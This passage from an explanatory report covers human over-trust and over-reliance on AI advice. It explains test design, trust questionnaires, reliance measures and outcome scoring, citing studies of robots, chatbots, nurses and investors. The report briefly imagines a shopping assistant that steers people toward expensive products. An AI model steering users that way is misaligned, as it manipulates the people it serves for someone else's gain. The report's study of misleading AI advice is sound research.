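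This is evidence from human participants that the robot that wins trust fastest does not always get the best results. Winning trust made the results worse because the robot had to take a longer route. Over-trust was not the cause, since the robot's map was correct and the people who stopped watching were right to do so. Zahedi and colleagues note that a robot unsure of its own map should not encourage complete trust, and suggest building in a heavy penalty for failures that happen while nobody is watching.

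A team can also change who does the work. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) argue that a team needs only enough trust for its current task. If the robot's abilities no longer suit the task, the team can reduce trust or give the person more control.

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), a simulated robot collected objects from shelves while a person supervised. Unlike the table-clearing robot, it could ask for help. The team scored 3 points when the robot succeeded, 1 when it asked the person to take over, 0 when the person interrupted and −4 when the robot failed.

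On hard objects the robot succeeded 75% of the time, so an uninterrupted attempt earned an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points. Asking for help earned 1 point, so attempting the object was better only if the person let the robot proceed more than 80% of the time. In a model fitted to 33 people, those with high trust let it proceed 94% of the time and those with low trust 43%. The planner asked for help with hard objects unless the probability of high trust was above 0.73, which is almost exactly where the chance of the person letting the robot proceed reaches 80%.

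In a test with 18 people, the median score was 84 with this policy and 69 with a robot that never asked for help (p = 0.0007). Trust, measured by questionnaire, was also higher (50.7 against 44.9). Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help can build trust because it makes the robot seem careful. They estimate a 13% chance that asking moves someone from low to high trust, but this is very uncertain, with a standard error of 17 percentage points. No robot in the experiment asked for help with every hard object, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from tracking trust and how much simply from asking.

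Trust and results rose together here because the robot succeeded often enough to make its attempts worthwhile. If its success rate on hard objects fell below 5/7, or about 71%, asking for help would be the better choice however much the person trusted it. The robot that breaks nine glasses in ten succeeds far less often than that, so it should ask for help every time.

An AI adviser can respond to high trust openly, by giving people a reason to doubt its answer. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested this with a simulated AI that advised people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each case. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When trust was above 8, the AI added reasons why its answer might be wrong, which cut over-reliance in those cases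 by 10–23% and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. Adding such reasons to every answer helped less.

This system relied on people reporting their trust after every case, which would be tiresome in ordinary use. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of estimating trust from behaviour alone, but none was accurate enough to identify when trust was very high or very low.

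## Designing a test that can reveal over-trust

A test can reveal over-trust only if some of the AI's answers are wrong and participants have a fair chance of rejecting them. Suppose the supplier that gave its casting AI a more confident tone now wants to know whether the change made inspectors' decisions worse. The supplier must choose which castings to use, which groups to compare, when to show the AI's answers and whom to recruit, and a poor choice on any of these could hide any harm.

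### Choosing the cases

The supplier first needs to know which castings are sound, using a source other than the AI. Cutting each casting open would show this. Many tasks have no such check, so testers turn to expert opinion. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Three automotive experts decided the right answers without seeing the AI's advice or the sales website's own price rating. Seeing the advice might have swayed them, and some of the AI's mistakes would then have counted as right answers.

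Tasks such as writing a report or an email may have no single right answer, and Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have mostly avoided them. One way to test for over-trust in these tasks is to plant known errors in a draft and count how many the reader leaves in.

The AI also has to be wrong often enough for the test to detect over-trust. In the original example, the inspector was right and the AI wrong on only 12 castings in every 100, and only those castings can show whether inspectors abandon a correct judgement for bad advice. Suppose the new tone makes inspectors do so 40% of the time instead of 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level, the supplier needs about 350 such decisions for each version of the AI, or about 2,900 castings per version. The supplier will actually need more, because decisions by the same inspector tend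 to be similar.

Picking castings so that the AI is wrong on half of them would reduce the number to about 1,200. But inspectors who notice that many mistakes will probably trust the AI less than they would at work, so the over-trust may disappear during the test. Whatever error rate it picks, the supplier should measure acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, then weight the results by how often each occurs in real use.

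The errors should also vary in severity. If every error in the test is a false alarm, the supplier will learn nothing about missed cracks, which cost three times as much to fix.

Simulating the AI makes all this easier to control, and seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so. But invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than a real AI's. Mishra and colleagues found a good compromise by collecting real answers from GPT-5.1 in advance, then selecting 64 car listings so that the AI was right on exactly three-quarters of them.

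### Choosing the comparisons

The supplier should randomly assign inspectors to the old tone or the new one and keep the AI's answers identical, because greater accuracy in the new version could raise scores and hide any harm from the tone. A third group should work without the AI. The supplier can score the AI alone without participants, since it already has the AI's answers.

Splitting each comparison by whether the AI was right helps reveal over-trust. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. Their estimates imply that people with advice were about 5.5 percentage points more accurate than people without it when the AI was right, and about 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the overall result was a gain of about three points, which would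 not reveal the loss on its own.

A tester can reveal over-trust by holding the AI's accuracy fixed, as Mishra and colleagues did in the used-car experiment. Their AI judged each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together, and it was equally accurate whether the first two verdicts agreed or not. Some of the 240 participants saw only the combined verdict, while others saw all three. Showing all three raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but it also lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The effect appeared when the photographs and specifications led to the same verdict. People seem to have taken this agreement as confirmation, although it didn't make the advice more likely to be right.

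That control separates persuasion from useful information, but it also makes the test less realistic, because agreement between two sources is often a sign of accuracy in real life. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the same display would mislead people in an ordinary product.

Participants' overall accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plain verdict to 66.9% with all three verdicts and explanations. Both figures are below the 75% the AI scored alone. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether its advice helped.

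The experiment had 60 people in each of four groups, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.9 percentage points between two groups. A supplier who ran a test of that size and found "no significant difference" could still be losing several castings in every hundred.

### When to show the advice

In a two-step protocol, people answer first, then see the AI's advice and may change their answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gives a typical sequence. Participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show they had read it. Finally, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again.

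Recording each person's answer before they see the AI's shows whether they change it afterwards. If an inspector switches from "cracked" to "sound" after seeing the AI's answer, the AI's advice is the likely reason. Guo and colleagues add that a tester can also use these first answers to calculate the best score anyone could get by combining them with the AI's answers.

However, asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may change how they think. Someone who would normally glance at the AI's answer and move on has to form their own view first, and may then want to defend it. Some designers add this step because it can reduce over-reliance. A two-step test could therefore make a product look safer than it is.

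People tend to keep their own answers. In the datasets pooled by Berger and colleagues, people who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. These figures don't show how much of this tendency came from having committed to an answer.

Showing the advice from the start is closer to how many products work, but the tester can't tell whether an inspector who agrees with the AI was persuaded or already thought the same. Adding a group that works without the AI partly solves this. Suppose the AI gets 20 cases wrong, and inspectors judge 12 of them correctly without its advice but only 8.4 with it. On average, the advice seems to have overturned 3.6 of 12 correct judgements, or 30%. This estimate mixes persuasion with lost effort, because the same drop would appear if inspectors with the AI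 looked less carefully.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a process with two or more steps and four showed the advice at once (some did both). The review probably overstates how common the two-step protocol is, because it included only studies that measured appropriate reliance, and several of the usual measures require an answer given before the advice.

A supplier that can afford it should run both versions of the test. The version that matches the real product gives the more believable joint score, and the two-step version, in which people answer first, helps to explain that score. If the two versions give very different scores, answering first has probably changed people's behaviour.

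### Letting people say "I don't know"

Most tests force people to choose an answer, but at work people can often ask a colleague or leave a question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how often people decline to answer when an AI is available. In five experiments with 3,132 people, participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

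In the first experiment, some participants could ask the AI each question. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the later experiments used its recorded wrong answers. Experiments 2 to 4 also tested the effect of money by paying some participants ten cents for a right answer and deducting ten cents for a wrong one, with no deduction for declining to answer. In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

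| Experiment | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": with AI | Right: no AI | Right: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, recorded answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
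| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment. With no money at stake, it also cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2% across experiments 2 to 4. Since people with the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, its advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right unaided. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, access to the AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake.

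A test that forced people to answer would have missed much of this harm. In experiment 3 without money, wrong answers rose from 40% to 87%. Of those 47 extra points, 17 replaced right answers and 30 replaced "I don't know". If the people who would have said "I don't know" had been forced to guess, most would probably have been wrong even without the AI, so it would have appeared to do them little harm. A tester should therefore let people decline to answer and count wrong answers separately from unanswered questions.

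A small addition to a test may change how often people decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking for a confidence rating after every question encouraged guessing. When they dropped the ratings in experiment 3, "I don't know" answers rose from 17% to 32% among people who had neither the AI nor money at stake. They ran the experiments separately, so they can't be sure that dropping the ratings caused the rise.

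The marking may have widened the gap in accuracy. For a question about which vehicle a character drives, the researchers accepted "a car" as right, so a vague guess could be marked correct while the AI's answer, which named the wrong car model, could not. The marking doesn't affect the steep fall in "I don't know" answers. The experiments show over-reliance, but the researchers didn't measure trust, so the results don't establish whether over-trust caused it. The researchers suggest that people may have trusted the AI, but also that having any answer to hand may make it feel easier to commit to one.

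### Testing good advice as well as bad

An AI that is always wrong can only do harm, so a test that uses one can measure how much damage errors cause when they occur, but not whether people would be better off without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues chose bad advice so that nobody could explain their result as sensible use of a reliable tool. They acknowledge that "I don't know" answers might not fall as sharply if the AI were usually right.

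In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions with an optional chatbot that had hidden instructions to give right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others. Compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way at any error rate, access to the chatbot would raise overall accuracy as long as it was right more than 15/40, or 37.5%, of the time. A test using only wrong answers would have found only the 15-point loss.

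The average can mislead too, according to Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University who study how people work with machines. They describe their experiment on nurses in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, each of whom reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. They worked under four conditions:

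- with no AI
- with the AI's percentage estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- with notes from the AI highlighting relevant data
- with both the estimate and the notes

Participants rated their concern about each patient, and did well if they were more concerned about the real emergencies than about the other patients. Compared with working without the AI, they did 53–67% better when its estimates were most accurate and 96–120% worse when its estimates were most misleading. A 100% drop means they no longer distinguished between the two groups, and a larger drop means they were more concerned about the patients who were not in danger.

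On their own, nurses easily handled some of the cases the AI got badly wrong. The notes did little to help. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the data beside a wrong estimate didn't support it. Rayo said the estimate, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

Morey and colleagues conclude that testers should look separately at cases where the AI does well, poorly and in between, because a good average can hide rare but severe failures. This is sound advice, particularly where one mistake can kill, but testers also need to know how often each kind of case occurs. A tool that misleads nurses once in ten thousand patients may still save lives overall. The study's most extreme figures also depend on only a few of the ten patients, so another set of cases might give quite different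 percentages.

### Stakes, time pressure and repeated use

People take more care when they can lose money on mistakes. In the film experiments, participants with money at stake asked for the AI's advice less often than those without (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in experiment 3), and they got more answers right when they had the AI. But over-trust remained. Under the payment rule, people in experiment 3 would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 3 cents without it. They would have lost nothing by declining every question.

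Paying for accuracy gives participants a reason to try, and makes it harder to blame over-reliance on boredom. Mishra and colleagues paid everyone a flat £2.50, so their participants had no financial reason to check the advice. But a bonus for each right answer can make people more careful than they would be at work. The supplier should copy the real incentives as closely as possible, including any penalty for working slowly.

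The designer should also choose time limits carefully. The used-car experiment made participants spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, which prevents careless clicking but also removes the time pressure that might lead someone to accept an answer without reading it. Shaw and Nave found that correct chatbot answers reduced the harm from time pressure, while wrong ones lowered accuracy whether or not people were rushed. In another experiment, they paid participants for each correct answer and told them after each question whether they were right, but wrong advice still did harm. This feedback may help people learn when to doubt the AI, so a test should include it only if real users would also get it.

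A single session may also be too short for over-trust or complacency to develop. Raees and Papangelis found that most researchers measure reliance in one-off interactions, and few follow it as people gain experience. A better test would run for days or weeks and include some AI errors after a long run of right answers. But longer use could reduce over-trust if people discover which cases the AI handles badly.

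### Choosing the participants

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices, often workers recruited online. The studies averaged 309 participants, and it would be hard to recruit that many surgeons or pilots. But in nearly half of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise.

Results from novices can overstate the harm an AI would do to experts, because novices may be worse at spotting bad advice. They can also understate it, because novices make fewer correct judgements that bad advice could overturn. If a novice would have been right on only two of the castings the AI gets wrong, accepting all the AI's mistakes adds two errors, compared with 12 for the inspector. Mishra and colleagues excluded professional car dealers because they might have done too well for the experiment to detect any change, but dealers may also be the people whose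 results would suffer most from wrong advice.

Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Their nurse experiment is weak evidence on this point, because most of the participants were undergraduates and only 12 were licensed nurses.

A tester can check whether skill matters by having everyone judge some cases without the AI. Berger and colleagues did this with five of their datasets, dividing people into three groups by their unaided accuracy. All three groups did better on average with advice than without it, though they may still have done worse on the cases the AI got wrong.

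The supplier could test its instructions on online volunteers, but should run the main test with working inspectors. Morey and colleagues' laboratory usually tests technology with only 20 to 30 participants. A group that small can reveal a large failure, such as most inspectors passing an obvious crack because the AI called the casting sound. It will usually miss a rise from 30% to 40% in how often inspectors defer to the AI, unless each inspector judges very many castings.

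## Measuring trust and reliance separately

Testers measure trust by asking people about the AI, and reliance by recording what people do with its answers. The supplier of the casting AI needs both. If inspectors accept more of the AI's answers after the change of tone, their trust ratings may help explain why. If the ratings rise but inspectors accept no more answers than before, the supplier has learned only that they think better of the AI.

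Published studies don't always distinguish trust from reliance. Raees and Papangelis note that some researchers call people's opinions of an AI "perceived trust" and people's behaviour towards it "demonstrated trust". When a study reports that trust went up, readers should therefore check whether the researchers asked participants how much they trusted the AI or only observed their behaviour.

### Asking people how much they trust an AI

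The table-clearing study by Chen and colleagues measured trust with four questions from the human factors researcher Bonnie Muir. Two of them are "To what extent can you count on the robot to do its job?" and "Overall how much do you trust the robot?" The other two concern how predictable the robot is from moment to moment and how much faith the person has that it will handle similar situations in the future. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the four answers into one score.

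The questions are quick to answer and cover expectations about the future as well as opinions of past work, but averaging the answers can mislead. Someone who has watched a robot break nine glasses out of ten might reasonably give it 7 for predictability and 1 for everything else. The average, 2.5, understates how certain this person is that the robot is bad at its job. The questions are also about the robot as a whole, so they can't show that someone trusts it with bottles but not with glasses.

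Another common questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has 12 statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Some express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and others express trust, such as "The system is reliable". It also measures whether people suspect a system of being deceptive, which Muir's questions don't. That matters for a shopping assistant that knows its products well but steers people to the expensive ones. But one of the statements is "I am familiar with the system", so a long-standing user can score higher without having more trust in the system. Shaw and Nave used a three-item version, which is faster to complete but covers less.

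Neither questionnaire can reveal over-trust by itself, because a score of 5.5 out of 7 can't be compared with an accuracy of 80%. A tester can measure over-trust by asking, "How many of the next 100 castings will the AI judge correctly?" If an inspector answers 95 and the AI gets 80 right, the inspector over-trusts it by 15 castings. Asking separately about cracked and sound castings would show whether the mistake is confined to one kind. The question doesn't measure wariness or other feelings, so it works best alongside a questionnaire.

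The timing of questions about trust affects what the answers mean. A rating given before the task reflects the AI's reputation and what the instructions said about it. Ratings given during the task show how trust changes. A single question, like the 0-to-10 rating that Srinivasan and Thomason used after each case, is short enough to repeat, but repeated questions may make people think harder about the AI than they normally would.

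A trust rating at the end of the task is the least disruptive, but it is affected by how the task went. Someone who has accepted the AI's answers all afternoon may report high trust partly to make sense of that. The last few cases can also have too much influence. If an inspector's ratings are 6, 6, 6 and then 2 after the AI makes an obvious mistake, the final rating is a poor measure of the trust behind the earlier decisions.

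### Trust in AI and trust in this AI

Many studies ask people about AI in general, which is a poor substitute for asking about the system they are using. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) used a 20-item questionnaire that includes "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" and "Artificially intelligent systems can help people feel happier". Someone who worries about surveillance could agree with the first statement and still expect an AI to read invoices accurately.

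Pearson and colleagues asked 295 participants to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI or from people, which was right half the time. Among participants who saw "AI" predictions, those with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. Among those who saw "human" predictions, general trust in other people made no difference.

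The result fits the idea that people who like AI defer to it too readily. But participants filled in the questionnaire after the task, and the researchers didn't try to change anyone's attitude. People who like AI might instead be worse at spotting AI-generated pictures.

### Counting what people do

Three common measures of reliance ignore whether the AI was right:

| Measure | Formula | Example |
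|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers | 87 matches in 100 cases: 87% |
| Switch rate | Changes to the AI's answer ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's | 21 changes in 34 disagreements: 62% |
| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate) | First £40, AI £80, final £60: 20/40 = 0.5 |

The agreement rate is the easiest measure to collect because it needs only the final answers, but it doesn't distinguish trust from independent agreement. The first two examples in the table describe the original casting inspector, who agreed with the AI on 66 castings before seeing its answers and switched to its answer on about 21 of the other 34. A second inspector might agree with the AI on 87 castings before seeing its answers and never switch. Both have an agreement rate of 87%, but the second has not relied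 on the AI.

The agreement rate also understates changes in reliance. When the AI's confident tone made the inspector more deferential, the switch rate rose from 62% to 93%, but the agreement rate rose only from 87% to 98%, because both agreement rates include the 66 castings on which the inspector and the AI already agreed.

Agreement with a prediction can be mistaken for reliance on it. In the face experiment, participants' answers matched the prediction on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the predictions strategically, relying on them more when they were useful. But people who ignored the predictions would also match them more often when they were right. In the researchers' baseline, an earlier study without predictions, people were right about 67% of the time. People answering on their own at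 that rate would match about 27 of the 40 right predictions and about 13 of the 40 wrong ones.

Right predictions added about 3.5 matches over that baseline, and wrong ones added about 4. On these figures, participants followed the predictions a little but showed no sign of knowing which to follow. That would explain why their 66% accuracy was almost the same as the baseline. The comparison is rough because the baseline comes from different people.

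The switch rate, also called the reliance level, avoids this problem by counting only disagreements. It is the share of disagreements in which the person ends with the AI's answer. Measuring it requires a two-step protocol, since the tester must know the person's first answer. Some people would change their answers on a second look even without advice, and a tester can estimate how many by asking another group to reconsider without seeing the AI's answers.

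Weight of advice suits numerical answers, where people can move part of the way toward the AI's recommendation. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when the person's first estimate equals the AI's, because the formula divides by the difference between them, and it gives extreme values when the two are close. Someone who moves from £79 to £82 after seeing a recommendation of £80 gets a weight of 3. An average also doesn't show how individuals responded, since a mean of 0.5 could come from everyone moving halfway or from half the group accepting the advice and half ignoring it.

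Testers sometimes ask people how much they used the advice. In the face experiment, participants who said they always used the predictions were 5 percentage points less accurate than those who said they sometimes did, and 8 points less accurate than those who said they didn't. The answers were therefore informative, but people may not know how much an AI has influenced them. Steven Shaw said users often defer to AI without realising it (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*).

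None of these measures distinguishes good reliance from bad. An inspector who switches only when the AI is right could have the same switch rate as one who switches only when it is wrong, so a tester also has to score reliance against the correct answers.

### How closely trust and reliance go together

People who trust automation more don't rely on it much more, on average. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance, which they call dependence, and found that the correlation across people was quite low. In the experiments they reviewed that varied how reliable the automation was, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. A company that improved its AI and then surveyed users about their trust could therefore easily overestimate how much more they were using the AI's advice.

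The correlation is weak partly because trust is only one influence on behaviour. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) also lists the automation's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and the person's experience with the system. Slides on the National Academies website advise against using trust as a proxy for dependence, even though trust is easier to measure.

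Imprecise measurement also lowers the observed correlation. Suppose 70% of the variation in trust scores and 50% of the variation in switch rates reflects real differences between people, and the rest is noise. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.35. Switch rates calculated from only a handful of disagreements per person are noisy, so they will make the link look weaker than it is.

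Raising someone's trust can change their behaviour even when trust and reliance are only weakly correlated across people. Suppose one inspector's trust rating rises from 3 to 5 and their switch rate from 60% to 80%, while another's rating rises from 5 to 7 and their switch rate from 40% to 60%. Each relies on the AI more as their trust grows. But the inspector with the higher rating relies on it less than the other both before and after, perhaps because they are more confident in their own work. To measure the effect of a change to the AI, the supplier should compare randomly assigned groups, or the same people before and after the change, rather than compare trusting inspectors with sceptical ones.

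### Investors who preferred human advice

People can also say they don't want an AI's advice and then follow it as much as a person's. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, found this in three experiments with more than 1,250 people, according to the news report *Ненавидите нейросети? Это не мешает им влиять на ваш кошелёк* (Antipov, 2026). When first asked whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or an AI, most participants chose a person.

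Participants then made a provisional investment, with real money to gain or lose. They received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser and could change the amount. In all three experiments, AI advice changed people's decisions about as much as human advice did. In the one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but AI advice did not influence them any less than it influenced people who trusted AI more.

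An earlier poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes two such experiments, one in which 138 people received advice over 32 rounds and another in which 578 people received it over 26. Using many rounds measures each person's reliance more consistently than a single decision would, so the result is less likely to be due to noise.

Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation seems sensible. They didn't examine whether the advice was good, so the experiments show that it influenced people but not that people over-relied on it. Participants also could not choose their adviser, and most would have avoided the AI's advice if they could, so the results don't mean that distrust never affects behaviour.

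Roberts got a different result in an investment experiment with 384 people, run for a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics. Participants gave more weight to advice labelled as human than to advice labelled as AI, but only when the adviser recommended investing less than they had planned. The weight they gave to the AI's advice did not depend on the size of the stakes or on whether they were investing for themselves or someone else. If the preference for human advice is limited to recommendations to invest less, a tester could find a bias against AI or miss it, depending on how often the advice was to invest less. The City St George's result comes from more people and repeated experiments, but it may not apply equally to every kind of advice.

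### "Cognitive surrender" to a chatbot

Trust predicted behaviour much better in the experiments by Shaw and Nave, who use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When the researchers made the chatbot answer incorrectly, it gave the tempting wrong answer.

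In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 participants had the chatbot, and they consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. The second and third experiments, with 485 and 450 people, tested a time limit and a combination of payment and feedback. When participants consulted the chatbot, they followed its answers at these rates:

| Experiment | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
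| 1 | 93% | 80% |
| 2, no time limit | 80% | 75% |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67% | 72% |
| 3, no payment or feedback | 88% | 80% |
| 3, payment and feedback | 92% | 58% |

The alarming figures for wrong answers are agreement rates, and the researchers didn't record what people thought before they consulted the chatbot. The wrong answers were the ones that people find tempting anyway, so some participants would have given them without the chatbot. People without it got only 46% of the puzzles right in the first experiment.

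Accuracy gives a better idea of how often the chatbot changed people's answers. On puzzles where it was wrong, participants who could use it got 31.5% right, about 14 percentage points below the group without a chatbot. That figure includes puzzles on which they didn't consult it. If having the chatbot made no difference on those, the whole drop came from the roughly half on which they did. By this estimate, the chatbot's bad answers made people get about 27 more puzzles wrong in every 100 on which they consulted it. They would probably have got the other 53 or so that make up the 80% wrong anyway.

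In the first experiment, people with higher trust in AI consulted the chatbot more and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Each standard deviation increase in trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.7). That would raise a 50% chance of following it to about 78%. In the second experiment, people with higher trust were again more likely to follow answers, with right and wrong answers counted together. People with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were less likely to follow wrong answers in the first experiment, but fluid intelligence didn't predict whether people followed answers in the second.

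These results don't prove that trust caused people to follow the chatbot. Shaw and Nave didn't vary trust, and participants rated it after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have led them to report more trust. The comparison of frequent and infrequent users in the second experiment also seems to treat each puzzle as a separate participant, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Even so, average trust was much higher among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice (4.4) than among everyone else (3.5).

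These results may differ from those of the investment experiments partly because people could choose whether to use the chatbot. Someone who distrusts an optional chatbot can leave it closed, while Musso and Kappes showed everyone a recommendation. But choice can't be the whole explanation, since trust also predicted what people did after they opened the chat. A test of an optional AI should therefore record how often people consult it as well as how often they follow it. Shaw told Dolan that researchers should use a live, optional chatbot, because showing people a made-up "AI-generated answer" is not the same as letting them decide when and what to ask.

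Payment and feedback reduced reliance on wrong answers without reducing reliance on right ones. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while other participants rejected 20%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, whereas a general loss of trust would have made them reject more of those too.

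Participants who were paid for accuracy and given feedback may have become better at solving the puzzles themselves. Without the chatbot, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 42% for the others. Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together, so we can't tell which of the two helped. A company that pays staff for accuracy to reduce over-reliance might see no benefit if the improvement came from the feedback.

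People's confidence in their own answers also needs a separate measure. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, and people without it at 65. The chatbot users' confidence didn't fall significantly when the chatbot got more puzzles wrong. A tester who asks only "How confident are you?" might mistake high confidence for trust in the AI, or for evidence that the AI is helping.

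### What a trust score can stand in for

A trust score can help predict who will choose an AI or open it when they don't have to. It can also identify users who may be more likely to accept the AI's mistakes, though the investment experiments show that a low score doesn't guarantee that a user will reject them. A company that trained only its most enthusiastic users to question the AI could miss many of the people the AI influences.

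For the casting supplier, the trust score is most useful as a clue to why behaviour changed. If the new tone raises both trust and the switch rate, greater trust is a plausible reason for the extra switching. If the switch rate rises while trust stays the same, the supplier should look for another cause, such as wording that makes the AI's answer easier to accept than to question.

If trust rises and the switch rate doesn't, the new tone could still do harm by making inspectors less careful with their first answers. The supplier should also compare, under each tone, how long inspectors spend on each casting and how accurate their first answers are.

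## Scoring reliance against the right answers

To tell good reliance from bad, a tester needs to know whether the inspector's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were each right or wrong. This gives eight combinations, and researchers disagree about which count as over-reliance.

### Eight outcomes and three sets of labels

Raees and Papangelis divide researchers' definitions of reliance into three schools. The traditional school compares the AI's answer with the person's final answer and ignores the person's initial one. The appropriateness school considers only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. The dominance school looks at whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm. Of the 22 studies in the review, ten follow the traditional school, ten the appropriateness school and two the dominance school.

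The last two columns below show how many of the inspector's 100 castings fall into each row before and after the supplier gave the AI a more confident tone.

| First answer, AI's answer, final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
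| Wrong, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 17.6 | 20.9 |
| Right, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Right, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 8.4 | 1.2 |
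| Right, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Right, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 58 | 58 |

By the traditional count, the inspector accepted 11.6 of the AI's 20 wrong answers before the change (58%) and 18.8 after it (94%). Both totals include eight castings that the inspector would have got wrong anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object to counting such cases because they don't show whether the AI persuaded anyone. With those eight excluded, the inspector gave up 3.6 of 12 correct judgements before the change (30%) and 10.8 after it (90%).

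The traditional count is still useful to a company that employs the inspector to catch the AI's mistakes, because it measures how many get through. That figure is now 94%, including any mistakes the inspector also made independently.

Among the dominance labels, "beneficial over-reliance" means switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, which most people would call taking good advice. A study that uses these labels could report a fall in over-reliance that made the results worse.

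Researchers also divide by different totals. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as over-reliance only if the person was right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix counts the same cases but divides by all disagreements, which gives 10.8 out of 34, or 32%. The same inspector's over-reliance after the change could be reported as 94%, 90% or 32%, so a reader can't compare two studies without checking what each divided by.

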